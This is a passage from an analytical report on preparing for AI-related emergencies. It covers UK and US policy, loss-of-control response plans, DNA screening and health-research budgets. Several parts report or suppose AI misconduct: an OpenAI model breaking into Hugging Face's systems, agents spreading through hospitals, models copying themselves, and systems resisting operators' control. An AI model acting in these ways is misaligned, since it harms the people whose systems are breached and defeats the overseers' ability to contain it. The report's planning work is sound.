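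The largest joint project is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026. It will be an independent non-profit and will work first on early detection and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power, model credits (prepaid use of its models) and access to its models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These figures come from the government's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British life sciences company, will share its biological models and expertise.

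The companies' £200 million is worth less to the lab than £200 million in cash, because credits can pay for analysing thousands of viral sequences but not for nurses or vaccines. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value, since a developer pays for the computing but not the profit margin in its own prices. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the previous year at more than $12 billion, so its full promise would be about 1 per cent of a year's costs. CNA also lists £65 million of public money for developing countermeasures against pathogens, which is closer to what people usually mean by preparedness.

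Still, the lab has advantages that a purely private programme would lack. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency and the medicines regulator, so a useful tool could reach the people who need it. The main danger is that the lab comes to depend on two suppliers. If its scientists build a warning system around one company's model, they will have a problem when the credits run out or the company withdraws the model. Contracts that guarantee access during an emergency would reduce that risk.

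### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior figures from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and will ensure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and then an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

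The accord has no legal force, and Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also creates no common auditor and no single way of testing models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might make their tests more alike.

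The signatories also left room for legislation, accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This suits the argument for voluntary action, because companies could try out a method of auditing before Congress made it compulsory. But a law based on the accord's four layers would cover only how companies control their models, not how to treat patients or restore a hospital's records after an attack.

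### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge in the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the obvious example for critics of voluntary preparation, because the company removed the promise just as its models were becoming more capable, and no outsider could stop it.

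The company's reason was competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it falls behind, and a company with weaker safeguards may develop the dangerous model anyway. This is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but it also supports a law, since a rule that binds every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful.

OpenAI has a similar exception with more conditions. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and if the rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI could greatly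 weaken its own and still be more protective.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would let evaluators from outside organisations work inside it, whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators inside a company could notice a skipped test or an overly generous reading of a result, which an outsider would learn about late or never. However, they could not stop the company from rewriting its policy or withdrawing their access.

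Companies have nevertheless accepted costs without waiting for a law. In its November post, OpenAI says it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It did so within months of the Hugging Face breach, while the danger was still fresh in people's minds. Preparedness for a rare attack has to last much longer. After ten years without a serious incident, a chief executive would face much the same pressure to stop funding an expensive response team as a politician would to stop funding an idle vaccine factory.

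A company's leaders can change a policy in a meeting, while repealing a law takes a public vote. OpenAI already promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. A narrow law could require the same for every company framework. Developers could still revise their safeguards quickly, and governments and hospitals would know when a protection they relied on had been removed.

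## The case for general readiness over plans made for AI

All-hazards planners think hospitals, laboratories and emergency managers need much the same nurses, diagnostic tests and backup systems whatever caused the event, so a hospital does not need to know which disease or outage to expect. It could not tell this from AI companies' notices, even if the companies published every change to their safeguards.

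### One set of capacities for many causes

Outbreaks and storms gave British emergency services plenty of practice in the year to June 2026. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes an outbreak of meningitis B in Kent, where health workers ran vaccination sessions and handed out antibiotics. In May the government brought home more than 20 Britons after a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. In January three storms caused widespread power and water failures. A deliberate outbreak would call for the same vaccination teams as a natural one, and a cyberattack on the electricity grid would leave hospitals relying on the same generators as a storm would.

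Shared capacities also get more use. Suppose a region faces five kinds of emergency, each with a 5 per cent chance in a given year. A team that can help in only one of them will work about once in 20 years, while a team that can help in all five will work in about 23 per cent of years, or roughly one in four. The more widely useful team's staff therefore keep their skills, and taxpayers see some return.

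Jason Kaelber, who studies AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses jump between species, made the biological case for this approach in the defence magazine War on the Rocks in October 2026. He writes that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and that making one still requires laboratory supplies and hands-on training. Kaelber cites an experiment in which a Stanford team used AI to design viruses that cannot infect people. Of the designs the team tried to build, only those at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus worked. If that limit holds, an AI-assisted outbreak would look much like the outbreaks that health services already prepare for. Kaelber concludes that the best defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

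He would add a few measures against deliberate misuse, including screening DNA orders and, if other countries fail to screen, possibly controlling exports of DNA-making machines. He doubts that slowing development of the leading chatbots would help much in biology, because researchers who design proteins and viruses mostly use specialised models that cost far less to build.

Kaelber's argument supports flexible capacity better than it supports a stock of finished drugs. One reason is that AI can, by his account, help someone alter a known virus so that existing drugs no longer work against it.

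### Choosing which capacities to build

No country can afford every capacity that might be useful, so all-hazards planners need a way to choose. Defence and homeland security officials use capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do rather than which threat is most likely. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They point out that experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, and that British planners who prepared for influenza did not anticipate how COVID-19 would spread. They think it is easier to imagine that an event has happened today than to forecast one, and then to ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need.

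The method begins with a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: biological threats, cyber threats, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each class, they choose three axes, each with two possible values, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. In biology, the axes are whether someone intended the harm, whether that person had permission to use the AI for that purpose, and whether few or many people have access to it. For cyber threats, they replace the permission axis with whether the AI acts alone or a human approves the decisive step. If several scenarios fit one combination, they pick a more severe one.

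Declaring the axes in advance stops planners from filling the scenario library with whatever threat is on their minds. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government drew up in the mid-2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities also emphasized terrorism. A different team would still choose different axes, but outsiders can see the choice and dispute it.

Next, the planners list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. For example, pairing "contain" with "deployment" means stopping a model that people are already using. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 such pairs. Raters then assess each capability in each scenario, using three yes-or-no gates and two scales from 1 to 3.

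| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable (gate) | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? |
| Necessary (gate) | Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could do the job? |
| Effectiveness (1 to 3) | From no noticeable difference (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3) |
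| Side effects (1 to 3) | From money and effort alone (1) to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger (3) |

A "no" for deployable is a reason to prepare, because it means officials cannot improvise the capability. The raters must also decide when the government would act, by moving through the scenario in steps until the government needs the capability, knows that it should use it, and can reach the target.

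Finally, a government applies a decision rule, which states what a capability must achieve to count. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule. A cautious government might count only capabilities with few side effects, while another might count only those that change the outcome. Both can use the same ratings without estimating how likely each scenario is.

### One capability in two emergencies

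This example rates the capability to order an AI company to cut off access to a model. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from the study.

In the biological scenario, an attacker has used a popular chatbot while preparing an attack, and the disease has reached several cities. On the first day, doctors do not know that anyone caused it, so officials have no reason to act against a model. Three weeks later, investigators find the attacker's conversations. Cutting off access might now stop someone else from getting the same help, so the capability is applicable. But it will not slow a disease that is already spreading from person to person, so effectiveness is rated 1. The response can succeed without the cut-off. Side effects are rated 2 because businesses and clinics also use the model. Officials have had weeks to arrange the cut-off, so they could manage it without having prepared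 before the attack.

In the cyber scenario, AI agents running on a company's model spread through hospital networks without human direction. Six hours after the first failure, the company and the government trace the agents to the model. An order to cut off access to the model would stop them, so its effectiveness is 3. The order is also necessary, because the agents spread faster than technicians can remove them hospital by hospital. By the next day the agents will have reached the hospitals' backups, and the order will do much less good. If no official has the power to give the order, or knows who to call at night, the government will not act in time, and stopping the agents will depend on the company acting by itself.

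| | Biological scenario | Cyber scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Yes | Yes |
| Effectiveness (E) | 1 | 3 |
| Necessary (N) | No | Yes |
| Side effects (X) | 2 | 2 |
| Deployable without preparation | Yes | No |
| "No-regret" rule: A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Fails | Passes |
| "Decisive-only" rule: E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Fails | Passes |
| "Do-no-harm" rule: E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| "Load-bearing" rule: N, E ≥ 2 | Fails | Passes |

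The capability scores 50 per cent under three of the rules and zero under the do-no-harm rule. A government that accepts some side effects should settle the legal power and the night-time contact now, because the deployable row is marked "no". The result also depends on the scenario. If the agents ran on the attacker's own computers, using a model anyone can download, there would be no company to receive the order.

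### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. A full assessment would need several experts to rate each of 1,820 combinations (65 capabilities in 28 scenarios). The researchers say they consider their results tentative, and the figures below are better read as examples of the method's output than as measurements of any government.

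The raters thought a government would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyber, compared with 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. Governments could rely more on existing institutions in biological and cyber emergencies. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, whereas biological scenarios depended on only a few.

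These results give all-hazards planners some support on biological and cyber threats, although even there the gap was more than a third. They also suggest that "biological" and "cyber" are poor headings for a plan. Scenarios within a class differed about as much as the classes did, so whether someone intended the harm, or whether the AI acted alone, may matter more than the kind of harm.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while stopping a deployed model rose to 32 per cent, the highest score. Coordination helps a little in most emergencies, whereas containment is useful in fewer but sometimes decides the outcome. A government that funded only widely useful measures could therefore end up without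 containment.

### The British assessment

The British government already uses capability-based planning for all kinds of emergencies. In its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, officials assessed how well 23 response capabilities had prepared the government for a set of reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated red team also challenged the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. Separate local assessments have covered risks including cyberattacks, excess deaths, and chemical, biological and radiological incidents.

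The Cabinet Office says the government is now acting on the "systemic findings". But the assessment is internal, so people outside government cannot judge how serious those findings are or whether the red team changed any of them. A UK parliamentary committee has told ministers not to be "unduly opaque" about security and to report every year on strategies such as the Resilience Action Plan, which the assessment is part of.

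The British method also differs from the academic one because officials base their scenarios on the national risk assessment, in which a lead department estimates how likely each risk is over the next two to five years. According to Mengesha and colleagues, that assessment leaves out risks with less than about a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year, and the government treats AI as a chronic risk that builds up slowly rather than a possible sudden emergency. The 23 capabilities may therefore cover a pandemic well, but officials may not have considered who could order a company to switch off an AI model.

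Britain's all-hazards approach allows plans for particular threats. The government has separate strategies for biological security and pandemics, and an action plan for its own cyber defences. It could add a plan for AI without replacing the general system.

### Why some planners want a plan for AI

Supporters of AI-specific plans argue first that governments need to settle who has authority in an AI incident. In an outbreak, officials know which agency leads and roughly what it may order. Few governments have decided who may shut down an AI model or cut off the data centre where it runs, and adding hospital staff would not settle that question. Mengesha and colleagues, whose own pilot suggests that governments are least ready for tasks involving companies' AI systems, cite a 2024 study by Akash Wasil and colleagues that examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond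 to AI-related security threats.

The research organisation RAND has worked on the hardest case, an AI system that its developer no longer controls. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2025 RAND study by Elika Somani and colleagues that sets out how to detect a loss of control, escalate the response and contain the system. For example, companies that rent out computing power could watch for models copying themselves and suspend those models' access to hardware. A second RAND paper, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, outlines how governments could start writing a response plan.

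In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that the plan should depend on whether the system is working against its operators. If many AI agents interact in a harmful way that nobody intended, automatic circuit-breakers could stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system resists control, officials would need a planned series of increasingly strong steps. They might begin by isolating it, then shut down parts of the network or deny it computing power, and in the worst case cut off electricity. Cutting electricity could kill people, so governments would have to decide in advance who may order it.

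Loss of control of an AI system is a different danger from a criminal's cyberattack, but the two can look alike to the victim. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the people best placed to stop it worked at OpenAI. A general cyber plan would help the victim restore its systems but might not include a way for officials to reach the developer.

The need for speed is another argument for separate planning. The G7 has endorsed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Coller, the RNA biologist who wants a permanent Operation Warp Speed, says the planners were thinking of natural outbreaks, which start among animals in one place. With a designed pathogen, the first warning might be sick patients, and the disease could have spread around the world by day 100. This is a good reason to develop vaccines faster, but doing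 so would also help against natural diseases, so it does not by itself require a plan for AI. The argument is stronger for cyber emergencies, because a few hours can determine whether an order to cut off a model works.

An attacker could also design a weapon around known defences. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks vaccines would fail against someone who could use AI to produce many variants that evade immunity. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* quotes him and concludes that societies must work hard to stop people from making such weapons at all. If Esvelt is right, general readiness that relies on vaccines would be weak against a skilled attacker. His objection applies less to isolation wards or cleaner indoor air, which do not need to match a particular variant. Kaelber would reply that nobody can yet design viruses so freely, and the two disagree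 partly about how soon that will change.

### China's emergency system

China has brought AI into its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

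Zhang and colleagues think the framework is sound but lacks detail on catastrophic risks, because existing Chinese rules mainly cover content and ordinary security. Developers must already register public-facing models that could sway public opinion, and pass a safety assessment before release. The researchers would also make registration conditional on tests for dangerous capabilities and a frontier safety policy, their term for company frameworks like those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

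The researchers compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Most of the proposal therefore concerns prevention, although they also suggest cutting off dangerous models during an emergency and holding regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. They accept that safety policies work best for dangers that developers can foresee and measure. The general system would have to handle unforeseen dangers.

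That system had a mild test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They acted fast without a special law for AI agents, but the state controls those organisations, and the harm was far from catastrophic.

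### Where the two sides agree

RAND (2026) has also published a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks, and much of it would suit an all-hazards planner. Two of its nine measures, early warning and rapid response to outbreaks, would be just as useful in a natural epidemic. Two others are attribution and wider screening of customers and products, and Kaelber also wants such screening for DNA orders. The remaining five are specific to AI or to dangerous information, such as monitoring how people use models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

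Gruetzemacher's plan is the most specific to AI, but it depends on general readiness. He would strengthen food and medicine supplies and backup power, because leaders will hesitate to shut down a network if they think doing so will kill many people. Hospitals that can run for a week without their computers would make that decision easier, and would also cope better with ransomware or a storm.

Coordination is another point of agreement, and it is inexpensive. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution in advance for each kind of AI crisis, and check that they have working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, when the networks needed to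 be in place already.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about emergency powers over models and computing. The case for general readiness is stronger for an outbreak, because patients need the same care whether or not AI played a part, and switching off a model would rarely help them. In a fast cyberattack that runs on a company's model, general readiness would help hospitals cope, but stopping the attack could depend on an order that officials had prepared in advance. A government could add such arrangements to its existing cyber plan without building a separate emergency service for AI, but its legislature would have to grant any powers it lacks.

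## The case for putting prevention and everyday health care first

General readiness, such as standby factories, stockpiles and drills, costs money every year. Some critics would rather spend that money on preventing attacks, through model safeguards, checks on DNA orders and software repair. Others think public health money should go to the diseases people already have. The case for prevention is strongest if a catastrophic attack is a serious danger, while a remote danger favours everyday care.

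### Stopping an attack before it happens

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biology, began her career as a cancer biologist. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she recalls that her field put years of work into treating cancer and much less into preventing it, and says this gave her a lasting interest in addressing risks early.

Suppose an attack has a one per cent chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. Halving that chance would save an average of 5,000 lives a year. To save as many lives on average, a response programme would have to save half a million people in a single attack, which would mean reaching much of the population after the disease had begun to spread. The example leaves out the value of response in natural epidemics, which checks on DNA orders do not prevent.

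Model safeguards are the most familiar kind of prevention, but Guerra thinks they are not enough on their own. Her team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. An attacker would still need materials, so checking DNA orders can help no matter which model the attacker used.

### The Senate bill on DNA orders

Many leading American biotechnology firms already meet standards like those in a new Senate bill, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). No federal law requires all of their competitors to do so. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write binding rules (U.S. Senate, 2026).

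While the bill was pending, the White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The table compares the bill with the policy.

| | Senate bill | White House policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
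| Main requirement | Suppliers screen orders for listed sequences and verify their customers | Recipients buy only from certified suppliers, which screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious orders |
| How officials check | Audits, with adversarial tests at random intervals | Adversarial tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Penalty | Up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organisation | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility for more |
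| Status in mid-November 2026 | Not passed | Phasing in, with full force from October 2027 |

The bill partly addresses the worry that a law would lock in an outdated list of dangerous sequences. Officials would have to review the rules at least every two years and could quickly add new sequences provisionally. NIST would also research tools that predict what a sequence does, and these might detect a dangerous protein that AI has redesigned. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempted from the customer checks.

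The bill's sponsors describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader biosecurity strategy. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) likewise calls the bill a first practical step, because the United States still lacks clear oversight of biological risks.

The White House policy leaves a large gap because suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists obstacles including gridlock in Congress and the danger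 that the industry will gain too much influence over its own rules. She also notes similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. Foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

Even the advocates' targets would leave some gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of providers will screen both orders and customers. They also want 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They want published policies to leave an attacker unsure which providers fall short, since those providers would still be a weakness.

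### RAND's layered strategy

Guerra and her colleagues based their August 2026 strategy on the assumption that any one safeguard can fail. Six of its nine measures aim to stop an attack from developing, three of them by restricting access to dangerous information and AI tools. The other three of the nine are early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks, according to RAND's summary. But responding to outbreaks could well cost more than several kinds of prevention combined, so the number of measures is a poor guide to a budget.

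A prevention strategy should include response partly because attackers differ. A lone individual may give up when a model refuses to help or a DNA company turns down an order. A state can train its own scientists and make its own materials, so it may hold back only if it expects the attack to fail or to be traced back to it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that, for this reason, the RAND team treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Deterrence would be much less effective against someone who wanted to die in the attack or did not care about being caught.

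The strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a RAND podcast (2026). COVID-19 has about 7 million confirmed deaths, so such an event might kill 70 million people. If a very good response halved that toll, 35 million would still die. The case for putting prevention first is strongest for events of this size.

Prevention also has drawbacks. Scientists share much of their biological data openly, and restricting it could slow the search for new medicines. Guerra would limit only the most dangerous data and give legitimate researchers access to it. Some safeguards would take years to build, and several would be much less useful if only the United States adopted them.

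### "Fail only once"

Coller supports the screening bill but wants a permanent vaccine programme too, because the bill "would have to fail only once".

A simple example shows how far his objection holds. Suppose there is one serious attempted attack each year, and it succeeds if it gets past three safeguards. Each safeguard stops 80 per cent of the attempts that reach it. Only 0.8 per cent of attempts would succeed, but the chance of at least one success over thirty years would be about 21 per cent. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent.

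Prevention helps a great deal in this example, but a government would still be wise to have vaccines and isolation wards. Real safeguards would probably do worse than those in the example, since an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Companies also cannot easily tell how many people they have missed. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, but that count includes only the cases the company found.

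Coller's objection rules out relying on prevention alone, but a government could still fund prevention first. Once it has paid for the cheapest and most effective safeguards, another dollar may do more good in a vaccine programme.

### Cyberattacks already get through

Prevention is harder to rely on in computer security. The basic problem, described in the essay *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, is that defenders must fix every flaw while an attacker needs to find only one. Attempted attacks are also far more common than in biology. If a hospital faced 50 serious attempts a year and stopped 98 per cent of them, it would still suffer one successful attack a year on average. To cut that to one every ten years, it would have to stop 99.8 per cent.

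Ransomware gangs already get into hospitals, and even Hugging Face, an AI company, failed to keep out an OpenAI model. A hospital that spent its whole security budget on keeping intruders out would therefore be taking a bad risk. Even a hospital with excellent security needs backups and practised procedures for working on paper, because it will probably have to use them.

The case for putting software repair first is stronger at companies that supply many hospitals. A flaw in one supplier's product could let an attacker disable all of those hospitals at the same time. Fixing the flaw early might prevent that rare catastrophe, while each hospital's backups would help it recover from more ordinary attacks.

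### New priorities at the infectious disease institute

Other critics focus on patients who are ill today. In January 2026, leaders of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set new priorities for one of its largest parts, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). For about 25 years, the institute had divided its work into HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and everything else. *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya, 2026) replaces these with two aims: to study the infectious diseases that most affect Americans now, including HIV, and to study the immune system, allergies and autoimmune disease.

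NIH director Bhattacharya, NIAID acting director Taubenberger, and Powers argue that NIAID's earlier work neither prevented the COVID-19 pandemic nor spared Americans from one of the highest rates of excess death in the developed world. Meanwhile, nearly 40,000 people in the United States contract HIV each year, common infections kill or sicken tens of thousands, and allergic and autoimmune diseases have become more common. The three also admit that many Americans lost trust in the NIH during the pandemic, and they hope to regain it through research that helps patients.

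The three leaders think nobody can accurately predict the next outbreak, so the best way to prepare for it is to get better at treating common infections. Better influenza vaccines are their main example. They would also end NIAID's support for any research that could itself cause a catastrophe.

Patients with neglected conditions have reason to welcome NIAID's new research vision, which puts the study of the immune system alongside infectious disease. Ilana Golant, who founded the Food Allergy Fund, says federal research has often treated allergic and autoimmune diseases as secondary for decades. Golant (2026) praises the institute for the change in *NIAID's new research vision reflects an important shift*.

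About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget, or roughly $2.2 billion, pays for research on dangerous pathogens and on protection against emerging diseases and other threats, according to Van Beusekom (2026), in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*. The commentary does not say how much of that money the change would move. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, replies that viruses will keep evolving in wildlife and infecting people whatever the institute decides to study. Neglecting them, she says, "just makes us less prepared". In *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen accuses Bhattacharya and his deputy, Matthew Memoli, of putting their heads in the sand. She was responding to their essay against the usual approach to pandemic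 preparedness.

The pandemic death toll is weak evidence that NIAID's research failed. As the three leaders themselves say, the institute does not set health policy. It also does not run hospitals, and its scientists helped develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The needs of current patients are a better argument for putting prevention and everyday care first, because money spent on a rare disease is not available for a common one.

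### What else the money could buy

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a buyer gives up. A preparedness programme can pass the break-even test and still be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

Suppose a government has three options for spending $100 million a year. Everyday care would save 200 lives every year. An attack reserve would save nobody in an ordinary year but 20,000 people in a catastrophic attack. Shared capacity, such as laboratories and nurses who work in both settings, would save 150 lives every year and another 10,000 in an attack. The table gives the average number of lives each option would save per year.

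| Yearly chance of an attack | Everyday care | Attack reserve | Shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 20 | 160 |
| 1% | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| 3% | 200 | 600 | 450 |

With these invented figures, everyday care is best if the yearly chance of an attack is below 0.5 per cent, the attack reserve is best if it is above 1.5 per cent, and shared capacity is best in between. People who think biological attacks will stay very rare, like the laboratory practitioners Olvera interviewed in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, have good reason to choose everyday care. Someone with no firm view might choose shared capacity, which is never the worst option in the table.

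The comparison also works only if money taken from preparedness reaches patients. Van Beusekom reports that the NIH has lost about 20 per cent of its staff since January 2025. If the institute shrinks and the savings don't go to everyday care, the country loses some preparedness without gaining any care.

### How much everyday care can do in an emergency

Some spending on everyday health care also helps prepare for a biological catastrophe. A hospital laboratory that tests for influenza every winter has trained staff and working machines when a new virus arrives. Research on better influenza vaccines could help in an influenza pandemic, and perhaps against other viruses. Research on food allergies is less closely linked to preparedness, although a better understanding of the immune system may eventually improve vaccines in general.

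Everyday care is least useful against diseases that patients rarely have. A hospital rarely uses a unit for highly lethal infections in its routine work, and few companies would develop a smallpox treatment for today's patients. An attacker might choose such a disease for that reason. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that using one defence against both natural and deliberate threats used to be efficient, but that attackers can now design agents to evade surveillance and drugs meant for natural disease. Kaelber's doubts about AI-designed viruses make this less alarming, though he accepts that altered viruses could resist existing drugs.

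Putting everyday care first can also leave hospitals with little spare room, because a manager who wants to treat as many patients as possible will try to keep nearly every bed full. If 95 of a hospital's 100 beds are occupied and an outbreak brings in 30 patients, skilled staff can postpone operations and discharge some people early, but they may still run out of beds. Everyday care trains staff for an emergency, but keeping beds empty for one requires additional funding.

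## How much does AI change the danger to prepare for?

Supporters of the four views dispute facts that help determine whether it is worth paying to keep beds empty. They disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of an attack, whether a stockpile would help against an agent nobody has seen, and whether preparedness funding lasts through years when nothing happens. They also disagree about whether legal duties make hospitals and essential services readier, whether exercises can show if they are ready, and whether AI companies contain and report incidents when nobody compels them.

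AI could help an unskilled person make a known pathogen, or help skilled people alter a pathogen or design a new one. It could also help people carry out cyberattacks, or carry them out itself.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

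Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group often did somewhat better on single tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them grew human cells, against 55 per cent of the others, although chance could explain that gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the result is compatible with no help and with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

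The trial was too small to narrow that range. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against these models having a very large effect on beginners, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

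Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show manual techniques. But the models also often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises a later study of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which also found frequent wrong advice. These errors make the trial's result less reassuring about the future, because a better model could correct the advice even if it could not teach the manual skills. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at biology questions but still struggle to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Assembling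 plasmids was one of the tasks on which the models in the trial gave poor help.

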